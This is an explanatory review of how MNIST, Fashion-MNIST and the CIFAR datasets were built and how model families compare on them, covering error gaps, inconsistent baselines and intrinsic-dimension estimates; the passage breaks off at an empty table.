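# MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR as tools for studying how neural networks generalise

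## What are these datasets, and what is being studied with them?

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are public collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, shoes and bags, all in shades of grey. The two CIFAR datasets contain colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things. Each image has a class label, such as "7", "ankle boot" or "frog". Researchers use the datasets to train image classifiers and then measure how well those classifiers handle images outside the training set.

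These datasets are popular largely because they are small. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, attribute MNIST's popularity to how quickly researchers can try out ideas on it and to the ready-made loading functions in every machine learning library. Training on such small datasets takes so little computation that one person can train hundreds of networks that differ in a single respect, which few people have the resources to do with large models. Researchers therefore first tested much of what they believe about how neural networks generalise on these datasets.

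### Generalisation and inductive bias

The task has the same form for all four datasets. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (Cech, Wegen and colleagues, 2024) describes a supervised learning algorithm as one that receives training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and looks for a function f that maps inputs to targets. For MNIST, x is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values between 0 and 255, and y is one of ten digits. For CIFAR-10, x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Training adjusts the parameters of f to lower a cost function, which measures how badly f fits the training pairs. The researcher then runs the trained f on a test set not used in training.

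Generalisation is how well a trained model does on examples outside its training set, usually measured by its accuracy on a test set. The generalisation gap is the model's error on test data minus its error on training data. A network that gets 1% of the training images and 6% of the test images wrong has a gap of 5 percentage points. If a network fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals its test error.

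Training data alone does not determine how a model will generalise. For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), because the added term in g is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. Both have zero training error, but at x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9. Multiplying the added term by any constant gives another function that fits the training points just as well.

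A learning method has to return one of these functions, and its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one over others that fit the training data equally well. A method restricted to straight lines can only return f. A method that allows every cubic needs a further rule. Choosing the least curved function returns f again, while choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients returns x − x(x − 1)(x − 2)/7, which gives about 2.1 at x = 3.

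Image classification involves the same choice on a far larger scale. A 28 × 28 grid of pixels allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, and MNIST's training set labels 60,000 of them. A network's inductive bias comes partly from its design and partly from its training, and much of the research on these datasets aims to separate the two.

### Where the images came from

A test score measures generalisation only to images of the same kind as the test images, so how each dataset was made affects what its scores mean. MNIST, for example, grew out of a mismatch between two groups of writers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a training set of digits written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high school students. *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's home page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes the employees' digits as much cleaner and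 easier to recognise. Classifiers that misread under 1% of new digits from the employees misread about 10% of the students' digits. A score on NIST's test set therefore reflected both the quality of the method and the change of writers.

LeCun, Cortes and Burges therefore mixed the two sources. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits in each, then added employees' digits to bring each set to 60,000. No writer appears in both sets. The original images were 128 × 128 pixels in pure black and white. The three researchers shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box, which produced grey levels along the edges, and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 × 28 frame.

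They then cut the test set to 10,000 images. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the process and recovered the 50,000 missing test digits. They suspect the set was cut because a larger one was annoyingly slow to use on the computers of the time. The dataset was ready when Bottou joined the project in the summer of 1994, although later papers often date it to 1998.

Some of these steps left traces that bear on MNIST's use as a measuring instrument. Yadav and Bottou found that 5,001 of the test images come from students and the remaining 4,999 from only 48 employees. The employees' digits are so clean that they contribute little to the total test error, so what separates two good classifiers is mostly their performance on the student half. (The home page gives the order of the halves the other way round, with the easy images first. Yadav and Bottou matched the digits to their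 NIST sources one by one, and their account is the one to trust.)

They also found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. The choice of centring method also favours some kinds of model over others. LeCun and colleagues note that some classifiers that compare whole images do better when digits are centred by bounding box rather than by centre of mass.

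By 2017 the best classifiers had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues, who worked at the research arm of the online fashion retailer Zalando, built Fashion-MNIST as a harder replacement with the same image size, file format and split, so that a user only has to change the download address. They took front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products, each 51 × 73 pixels, and left out white products because these hardly stood out from the pale background. Their conversion had seven steps:

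1. Convert the thumbnail to PNG format.
2. Trim edges whose colour is close to that of the corner pixels.
3. Shrink the longest edge to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns.
4. Sharpen the image.
5. Extend the shorter edge to 28 pixels and centre the product.
6. Invert the brightness, so that the background becomes dark.
7. Convert the result to 8-bit greyscale.

Fashion-MNIST's labels come from Zalando's catalogue. In-house experts gave each product one "silhouette code", and a separate team reviewed the codes. The experts classified the products, not the 28 × 28 pictures, so some pictures may have lost the detail needed to determine their label. This is probably most common among shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats.

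CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University assembled that collection by searching image search engines for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database. They stored the results as 32 × 32 colour images, with the search term as a rough label. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, judged those labels extremely unreliable and paid students to make better ones. CIFAR is the acronym of the funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

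Each student received one class and went through all the images found by searching for its name or for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "ocean liner" for ship. The student kept an image only if it looked like a photograph, the class name was a likely answer to the question of what it showed, and it contained only one prominent object of the class. The object could be partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. Krizhevsky paid the students by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and he checked every label. He then removed duplicates and near-copies by comparing pixel values, and randomly assigned 5,000 images per class to the training set.

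CIFAR-100 was created later by the same procedure and has 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. On the download page for both datasets, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky groups the 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, so each image has a fine label ("turtle") and a coarse one ("reptiles"). Classes within a superclass are similar and should be harder to tell apart.

The parent collection is no longer officially available. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, of University College Dublin, and Vinay Prabhu, of the privacy company UnifyID, reported that it contained offensive pictures and used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. The creators took it offline permanently and asked users to delete their copies. Lero, Birhane's research centre, describes the withdrawal as a direct result of that work. The creators apologised in a statement, which The Next Web reprinted in *MIT removes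 huge dataset* (2020). They said the offensive content was there because they had collected the images automatically, using nouns from WordNet. They also said that eighty million images were too many to inspect by hand, and that people often cannot tell what a 32 × 32 pixel image shows, so inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image.

The slurs did not carry over into CIFAR's labels, because students had filtered images by hand for a short list of ordinary classes. CIFAR-100 still contains photographs of people scraped from the web, in the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page still lists the dataset, with a warning that web images may contain sensitive information and a note on the parent dataset's retraction. The withdrawal also made generalisation harder to study in practice, because it removed the natural source of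 fresh test images for CIFAR.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Colour | greyscale | greyscale | RGB | RGB |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100, in 20 superclasses |
| Training images | 60,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images per class | 7,000 on average | 7,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
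| Year | 1994 | 2017 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Purpose | trying out learning methods on real data with little preparation | harder drop-in replacement for MNIST | reliable labels for object recognition in tiny images | the same, with finer classes |

### The kinds of model under comparison

Seven families of model recur in experiments on these datasets. A linear model gives each class one weight per pixel and a constant, adds the constant to the weighted sum of the pixel values, and picks the class with the highest total. On MNIST it has 784 weights and a constant for each of the ten classes, or 7,850 numbers in all. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images without fitting any parameters, and gives a new image the most common label among the few closest to it. A kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity between examples. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the new image's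 similarities to the training images, and training sets only the weights. The support vector machine is the best-known kernel method in the MNIST literature.

The remaining families are neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of simple units and learn their own features. In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, so the network's design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a pen stroke produces the same response in one corner as in another. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and updates its description of each patch using information from the others. It does this through attention, which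 calculates how much each patch contributes to each update.

Members of two different families can fit the same 60,000 images perfectly and still make different predictions on new ones, just as f and g do at x = 3. These differences make the datasets useful for studying inductive bias.

### How widely researchers still use them

There seems to be no reliable count of how often these datasets were used across the whole field in 2025 or 2026. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*. They found that use of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, peaked in 2022, and read this as a sign that the classic vision benchmarks are becoming saturated. That inference does not easily extend to MNIST and CIFAR, which many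 people choose because they need little computing power rather than because they are hard.

Reviews of single subfields give firmer numbers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews work on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries. CIFAR-10 is the most used of the more than 20 datasets it lists, with 38 papers, followed by MNIST with 21 and Fashion-MNIST with 18; CIFAR-100 has 8. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reviews 56 papers on data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. It gives shares of 18.56% for ImageNet-1K, 11.34% for CIFAR-100 and 10.31% for CIFAR-10. These percentages match 18, 11 and 10 out of 97 dataset uses, and cannot be fractions of 56 papers. Both reviews cover earlier work, so they are better evidence of how established the datasets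 are than of how much they are used now.

Older popularity figures use different measures and cannot be combined to show a trend. *Complex-valued convolutional neural network classification of hand gesture from radar images* (2024) repeats a count in which MNIST was the most common dataset at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017 and CIFAR-10 was second. *Impact of ML Optimization Tactics on Greener Pre-Trained ML Models* (2024) reports that ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10 had the highest combined scores for likes and downloads among image classification datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024.

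### Three uses of a small dataset

Many new papers use these datasets to rank methods. *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) compares classical models with small quantum circuits on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and treats the three as a progression from simple grey shapes to natural photographs. Its main comparisons use 1,500 training and 300 test images per class. *Evolving Hybrid Quantum-Classical Architectures for Image Classification* (2026) describes the three datasets in the same order of increasing difficulty. A ranking of methods is useful if the difference between two methods is larger than chance would produce on a test set of the size used, and the order holds on other data.

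Researchers also tend to treat each dataset as a test of something particular. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) presents MNIST as a benchmark for fundamental learning dynamics, CIFAR-10 as one for generalisation and robustness, and CIFAR-100 as useful for judging the quality of representations. Cech and colleagues object to relying on such conventions. They argue that a dataset becomes standard through history and repeated use, which don't guarantee that its labels are sound or that it suits the research question. In an informal sample of 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard text dataset, they found none that analysed its suitability in depth. Their own inspection of MNIST confirmed that its labels are well defined, but whether the dataset is suitable still depends on how it is used.

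A dataset must meet different requirements when it is used to isolate the effect of one design choice. CIFAR-10 was first used this way, when Krizhevsky tested whether features learned from unlabelled images help with recognition. He trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, starting some from random weights and others from features learned on 2 million unlabelled tiny images. The networks that started from learned features did better on the test set. The absolute score matters little in such an experiment, but the two versions must be alike in everything else, and results on the dataset must be sensitive to the factor under study. If nearly every image is easy for both versions, the experiment can miss a real effect.

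A third group of experiments gives a minimal demonstration of some phenomenon. For example, a single network that has more weights than training images and does well on MNIST's test images refutes the claim that such networks must generalise badly. Small datasets are useful for this because other people can rerun the experiment in minutes and inspect every part of it. Some researchers have designed even smaller datasets for the purpose, such as MNIST-1D. But one demonstration only shows that the phenomenon can occur, not how often it occurs or how strong it is in large models with other training data.

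## How far apart do different kinds of model score on each dataset?

On all four datasets, deep convolutional networks and transformers make far fewer errors than fully connected networks with comparable training. Linear models do worse still on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where results for them are also available. The sizes of these gaps are harder to state, because the same gap can look large or small depending on whether one subtracts the two error rates or divides them, and because researchers often report quite different scores for nominally the same model.

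### The scores side by side

No single paper tests every kind of model on every dataset, so this comparison draws on several. Yadav and Bottou trained a range of models on MNIST without augmenting the data or cleaning the images. Their MLP has one hidden layer of 800 units, and their convolutional networks include LeNet-5, a small design from the 1990s, and the deeper VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Xiao and colleagues ran classical models on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, trying many settings for each model and running each setting five times. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag, 2026) reports an MLP result on Fashion-MNIST.

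In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested how well MLPs, which have no built-in knowledge of images, can perform on CIFAR. Their best MLP trained on CIFAR alone has six blocks with shortcut connections. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) without augmentation, and for up to 5,000 epochs with mirrored, cropped and blended images.

In *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021), Hassani, Walton and colleagues report scores for 15 convolutional networks and transformers on all four datasets, mostly after 300 epochs. They tuned the training settings for each model separately and report its best result. Their ViT-Lite is a scaled-down vision transformer. Their Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT) uses a small convolutional layer instead of cutting the image into patches.

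The table gives test errors on each dataset, in per cent. Every model was trained on that dataset alone, and the neural networks started from random weights. Where an entry is a range, the error lies between those two whole numbers.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Protocol | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 8–9 | 15.8 | | | best setting, mean of 5 runs | Xiao and colleagues |
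| Nearest neighbour | 4–5 | 14.6 | | | best setting, mean of 5 runs | Xiao and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 3 | 2.95 | | | | no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| Kernel SVM | 2.2 | 10.3 | | | best setting, mean of 5 runs | Xiao and colleagues |
| Kernel SVM | 1.47 | | | | no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 1.61 | | | | no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| MLP, 3 hidden layers | | 11.23 | | | at most 40 epochs, one run | Jalili Torkamani and colleagues |
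| MLP, 6 blocks | | | 41.9 | 69.5 | 100 epochs, no augmentation | Bachmann and colleagues |
| MLP, 6 blocks | | | 24.6 | 49.6 | 5,000 epochs, augmentation | Bachmann and colleagues |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | | | | 30 epochs, no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | | | | no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | | | | no augmentation | Yadav and Bottou |
| ResNet-18 | | | 6.8 | 24.4 | augmentation | Bachmann and colleagues |
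| ResNet-18, ImageNet design | 0.20 | 5.22 | 9.73 | 33.54 | 300 epochs, tuned | Hassani and colleagues |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR design | 0.72 | 4.68 | 4.92 | 23.37 | 300 epochs, tuned | Hassani and colleagues |
| ViT-Lite, 16-pixel patches | 0.32 | 6.76 | 21.55 | 47.13 | 300 epochs, tuned | Hassani and colleagues |
| ViT-Lite, 4-pixel patches | 0.23 | 4.84 | 6.43 | 26.06 | 300 epochs, tuned | Hassani and colleagues |
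| CCT | 0.18 | 4.44 | 3.47 | 19.08 | 300 epochs, tuned | Hassani and colleagues |

Comparisons are safest between rows from the same source, but even there the protocols can differ. Bachmann and colleagues give no ResNet-18 score without augmentation, so their ResNet-18 should be compared with the augmented MLP, at 24.6% error, not the unaugmented one, at 41.9%. Hassani and colleagues call their scores validation accuracies but list them alongside published test results. If they chose their training settings using the same images they report results on, their errors are slightly too low.

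### Percentage points and error ratios

If two models have error rates a and b, where a is larger, the gap between them is a − b in percentage points, and the error ratio is a/b. On a test set of 10,000 images, one percentage point is 100 images.

On MNIST, the MLP has an error of 1.61% and VGG-11 has an error of 0.37%, a gap of 1.24 points (124 images) and a ratio of 4.4. On CIFAR-10, the augmented MLP has an error of 24.6% and ResNet-18 has an error of 6.8%, a gap of 17.8 points (1,780 images) and a ratio of 3.6. The CIFAR-10 gap is about 14 times as large as the MNIST gap in points, but slightly smaller as a ratio.

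When two models both score close to 100%, a small gap in accuracy can be a large difference in the number of errors. On MNIST, the MLP scores 98.4% and VGG-11 scores 99.6%, which means the convolutional network eliminates about three quarters of the MLP's errors. Even a perfect score would have put VGG-11 only 1.61 points ahead, so the small gap doesn't show that the design of the network hardly matters on MNIST.

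The same error ratio can represent very different numbers of images. Halving an error of 0.8% corrects 40 test images, while halving an error of 50% corrects 2,500. Ratios are also unstable when the better model makes few errors. VGG-11 got 37 digits wrong, and Yadav and Bottou give 95% margins of 0.12 points for its error and 0.25 points for the MLP's. With the two errors at opposite ends of their intervals, the ratio could be as low as 2.8 or as high as 7.4. On the 50,000 test digits that they recovered, the MLP's error is 2.02% and VGG-11's is 0.53%, a ratio of 3.8, so VGG-11's advantage is still roughly fourfold on new images.

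The gap in percentage points and the ratio of error rates can rank datasets differently by how far they separate the same two models. Between the augmented MLP and ResNet-18, the gap grows from 17.8 points on CIFAR-10 to 25.2 on CIFAR-100, while the ratio falls from 3.6 to 2.0. The two measures can also rank differences between models differently within one dataset. On MNIST, going from the MLP to LeNet-5 lowers the error rate by 0.79 points and going from LeNet-5 to VGG-11 lowers it by 0.45, but the second step has the larger ratio, 2.2 against 2.0.

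Test images that every model gets wrong, because they are too ambiguous or badly labelled, reduce the ratio between two models' error rates but not the difference. If such images make up a fraction f of the test set, error rates of a and b become a + f and b + f. The difference is still a − b, but the ratio (a + f)/(b + f) moves towards 1 as f grows. For example, adding 4 percentage points of these errors to MNIST would raise the error rates of the MLP and VGG-11 to 5.61% and 4.37%. The difference would still be 1.24 points, but the ratio would drop from 4.4 to 1.3. A low ratio on a dataset can therefore come from its images and labels rather than from similarity between the models.

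### Does Fashion-MNIST separate models better than MNIST?

Xiao and colleagues offered Fashion-MNIST as a harder replacement for MNIST, and every classifier they tested with reasonable settings makes more errors on it. Their benchmark only partly supports the further claim that Fashion-MNIST separates good models from bad ones more clearly. The next table shows the scores of several classifiers at their best settings and how far each falls below the best kernel SVM. A decision tree classifies an image through a sequence of threshold tests on single pixels, and gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees.

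| Classifier | Error, Fashion-MNIST | Error, MNIST | Points behind SVM, Fashion-MNIST | Points behind SVM, MNIST | Ratio to SVM, Fashion-MNIST | Ratio to SVM, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 20.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| SVM with linear kernel | 16.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression | 15.8 | 8–9 | 5.5 | about 6 | 1.5 | about 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 14.6 | 4–5 | 4.3 | 2–3 | 1.4 | about 2 |
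| MLP, 100 hidden units | 12.9 | 2–3 | 2.6 | under 1 | 1.3 | about 1 |
| Gradient boosting | 12.0 | 3–4 | 1.7 | 1–2 | 1.2 | about 1.6 |
| Best kernel SVM | 10.3 | 2.2 | | | | |

Logistic regression trails the SVM by about the same number of percentage points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the ratio of their error rates is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST. The same is true of decision trees. Nearest neighbour and the MLP trail the SVM by more points on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. But nearly all the error ratios are smaller on Fashion-MNIST, as they would be if it contained many images that every classifier gets wrong.

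The larger network of Jalili Torkamani and colleagues provides some direct evidence of such images. It classifies 97% of trousers, sneakers and bags correctly, but only 71% of shirts. It labels most of the other shirts as T-shirts, pullovers or coats. Each class has 1,000 test images, so shirts account for about 290 of the network's 1,123 errors. A better model would classify some of these shirts correctly, but it isn't known how many.

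Most current work uses neural networks rather than the classical models in that benchmark, so the claim needs testing on neural networks too. The cleanest available test changes one design choice. Hassani and colleagues trained ViT-Lite with patches of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, while keeping the number of parameters between 3.7 and 3.9 million. The largest patches divide a CIFAR image into four pieces, and the smallest divide it into 64. The first two rows below compare these two patch sizes. The last two compare the best and worst of six convolutional networks: ResNets with 18, 34, 56 and 110 layers, and two widths of MobileNetV2, a design for phones.

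| Comparison | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Lite patch size, gap in points | 0.09 | 1.92 | 15.12 | 21.07 |
| ViT-Lite patch size, error ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Six convolutional networks, gap in points | 0.53 | 1.39 | 10.30 | 20.31 |
| Six convolutional networks, error ratio | 3.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Smaller patches reduce the error by the same proportion on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. That means 9 fewer misclassified images on MNIST, which could be due to chance, and 192 fewer on Fashion-MNIST, so Fashion-MNIST is clearly the more useful of the two for this comparison. The error falls more on CIFAR-10 than on either of them, both proportionally and in number of images.

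Among the convolutional networks, the high ratio of highest to lowest error on MNIST comes entirely from ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Their errors there are 0.73% and 0.72%, while the other four networks have errors between 0.20% and 0.30%. Yet these two are the best of the six on CIFAR-10. Without them, the gap on MNIST shrinks to 0.10 points and the ratio to 1.5, compared with 1.33 points and 1.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The two networks may have had less suitable training settings on MNIST, or differences this small may have little to do with design.

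The six networks rank in almost the same order on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, except that ResNet-56 and the wider MobileNetV2 swap places over a difference of one image, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 tie. On MNIST, the two best networks on CIFAR-10 come last. Six networks from one paper are limited evidence, but they suggest that Fashion-MNIST is better than MNIST for a quick indication of how convolutional networks will compare on photographs.

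Older convolutional networks stand out less on Fashion-MNIST. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) collects earlier results on the dataset, including accuracies of 90.14% for LeNet and 92.89% for VGG16. LeNet therefore beats the 2017 SVM by only 0.4 points, and the SVM's error rate is 1.04 times LeNet's. On MNIST, in Yadav and Bottou's experiments, LeNet-5 beats the SVM by 0.65 points, and the SVM's error rate is 1.8 times LeNet-5's. If these scores are comparable, Fashion-MNIST separates a small convolutional network from a kernel method less well than MNIST does, whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio of error rates.

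The differences among the best Fashion-MNIST models are again small. In *Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers for Fashion MNIST Classification*, Bouzidi, Hcini and colleagues (2024) recommend combining convolution with attention. The CCT, which combines them, has the lowest Fashion-MNIST error among the 15 models of Hassani and colleagues, but ResNet-110 misclassifies only 24 more test images. On CIFAR-100 the same two models differ by 429 images.

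### Published baselines disagree

Nearest neighbour reaches 95% to 96% accuracy on MNIST at best in the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues, but 97.05% in the results of Yadav and Bottou. This difference is unexpected, because a method with no random starting weights or training schedule should be the easiest to reproduce. The number of neighbours probably does not explain it, since Xiao and colleagues tried one, five and nine with little effect. Rescaling the pixels before measuring distances could produce such a difference, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell.

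A difference of that size can hide a real gap between model families. The MLP clearly beats nearest neighbour within each paper. Yadav and Bottou report errors of 2.95% for nearest neighbour and 1.61% for the MLP, while Xiao and colleagues report 4–5% and 2–3%. But comparing Yadav and Bottou's nearest-neighbour score with Xiao and colleagues' MLP score would make the two methods look nearly tied. Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. Yadav and Bottou could match the 1.6% error reported for an MLP in 1998 only by updating the weights after every five or fewer training images.

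The disagreements are larger for neural networks. The table of scores lists ResNet-18's error on MNIST as 0.41% in one row and 0.20% in another, a twofold difference as large as the one between an MLP and LeNet-5. On CIFAR-10, Bachmann and colleagues give its accuracy as 93.2%, while Hassani and colleagues give 90.27%. A rerun in the paper *ResNet* (2025), with at most 30 epochs, gives 89.9%. On CIFAR-100, the Bachmann and Hassani figures differ by 9 points.

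This is probably partly because "ResNet-18" refers to more than one network. Hassani and colleagues list theirs among the networks designed for ImageNet, whose images are much larger. It has 13 times as many parameters as their ResNet-56, which was made for CIFAR, but uses only about a third as many multiplications per image. This suggests that it shrinks the image early and applies most of its filters at only a few positions. Shrinking a 32 × 32 image early discards detail that a version adapted to CIFAR would keep.

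Differences in training can change which kind of model scores higher. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, trained a network with six convolutional layers for ten epochs. Its accuracy peaked at 74.77% on 5,000 images held out from the training set. The MLP of Bachmann and colleagues reached 75.4% without the convolutional network's built-in use of pixel layout, but it was trained for 5,000 epochs with augmentation. After 100 epochs without augmentation, its accuracy was 58.1%, 16.7 points below the convolutional network's.

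Pairing the models by training effort gives a much steadier picture. The convolutional network leads by 16.7 points when both have short training without augmentation, and by 17.8 points when both have augmentation. The ratio, however, rises from 1.7 to 3.6, because better training removed a larger share of the convolutional networks' errors than of the MLP's. (The convolutional networks in the two pairs are different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

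Fashion-MNIST has a similar reversal. In *Lightweight CNN with Data Augmentation and Batch Normalization for Fashion-MNIST Classification*, Tao, Shah and Farooq report 88.63% for a network with three convolutional layers, below the 89.7% of the 2017 SVM and slightly below the 88.77% of the MLP trained by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues. The MLP's score depends on its training settings. Jalili Torkamani and colleagues trained a small network and a large one with 5.9 times as many parameters, under four combinations of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The large network scored higher in only one of the four. Without regularisation, lowering its learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.21 points, from 87.56% to 88.77%, whereas the best small network was only 0.25 points behind the best large one. They trained each configuration once, so some of this variation may be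 due to chance.

One remedy is to train every model the same way. In *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,028 newly generated designs on each of their datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for 50 epochs with the same optimiser, cropping and mirroring. Under this protocol, MobileNetV2 reaches 64.29% on CIFAR-100, and one of the new designs reaches 65.52% with less than a tenth as many parameters. A longer schedule or stronger augmentation can't explain the difference.

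A shared protocol of fifty epochs favours designs that learn quickly, though. Bachmann and colleagues' MLP scored 70.1% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 epochs and 75.4% after 5,000. Tuning each model separately, as Hassani and colleagues did, avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for good settings. The shared protocol seems the better starting point for tracing a gap in scores to network design, preferably repeated with a short and a long schedule to see whether the models' ranking changes.

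### The best current scores

Websites that track records are a poor guide to the gaps between kinds of model because they mix results from different protocols, but they show how much the best scores can still improve. The lowest MNIST error on Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on MNIST* is 0.13%, or 13 test images, from a 2020 convolutional network. Another tracker, Wizwand's *image classification*, lists the best MNIST accuracy as 99.35% (0.65% error), which is worse than the plain VGG-11 of Yadav and Bottou.

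Fashion-MNIST's record is less certain. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on Fashion-MNIST* lists 99.06% as the top score, but that comes from personalised federated learning, in which many devices train together and each ends up with its own model. It is not comparable with the accuracy of one classifier on the standard test set. The next entry is 95.03%, which is below the 95.56% that CCT reached in 2021. Wizwand lists 96.91% as the best result, which is the most plausible figure for the current record.

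The leading CIFAR entries use pretraining, meaning the model first learned from a much larger collection of images. Codesota's *CIFAR-10* ranks first a vision transformer pretrained on the roughly 300 million images of JFT-300M, with a score of 99.5%. Wizwand lists 99.61%, as well as an entry of 100% that presumably measures something else. The best CIFAR-100 scores are 97.15% in Codesota's *CIFAR-100* and 95.96% in Wizwand. Without extra data, the CCT reached 98.00% on CIFAR-10 and 82.87% on CIFAR-100 after 5,000 epochs.

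On these figures, the lowest error achieved on Fashion-MNIST is now the highest of the four datasets, at about 3.1%, slightly above the 2.85% on CIFAR-100. Yet every model in the table of scores that was trained from scratch and tested on both makes at least four times as many errors on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on photographs probably helps much more with CIFAR's photographs than with small grey pictures of clothes, and fewer people may have competed for the Fashion-MNIST record. Another possible reason is that a few per cent of Fashion-MNIST's test images cannot be classified reliably at 28 × 28 pixels.

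## Why is CIFAR harder than MNIST?

A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image of 784, but size alone doesn't explain the higher error rates on CIFAR. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, and CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10, although the images in each pair of datasets are the same size.

Two other properties seem to matter more: how many independent ways the images vary, and how the labels are arranged among the images.

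### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it locally. For example, the ISOMAP dataset contains 698 pictures of a face sculpture. Each has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but two numbers for the camera's position and one for the lighting should determine every pixel value, so the intrinsic dimension should be 3. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates from eight methods on these pictures. Five are between 3.5 and 4.7, and the highest is 25.7.

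Nobody knows the full list of variables behind handwritten digits or photographs of frogs, so researchers have to estimate their number from the images. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a method based on distances between neighbouring images. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them quadruples the number of points inside. In d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours therefore lie at nearly the same distance from it. The estimate takes four steps:

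1. For each image xᵢ, find its k nearest neighbours and their distances T₁(xᵢ) ≤ … ≤ Tₖ(xᵢ), treating each image as a list of pixel values.
2. For each of the first k − 1 neighbours, compute log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), which is small if neighbour j is almost as far away as neighbour k.
3. Average these logarithms over the k − 1 neighbours and over all n images.
4. Take the reciprocal of the average.

As a formula, the estimate is

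d̂ = [ (1 / (n(k − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(Tₖ(xᵢ) / Tⱼ(xᵢ)) ]⁻¹.

Suppose k = 3 and an image's neighbours are at distances 5, 8 and 10. The logarithms are log(10/5) = 0.69 and log(10/8) = 0.22. Their average is 0.46, so the dimension estimated from this image alone is 2.2. With distances of 8, 9 and 10, the average is 0.16 and the estimate is 6.1.

The table gives Pope and colleagues' estimates for different values of k, followed by results from three other methods they tried. They did not include Fashion-MNIST.

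| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
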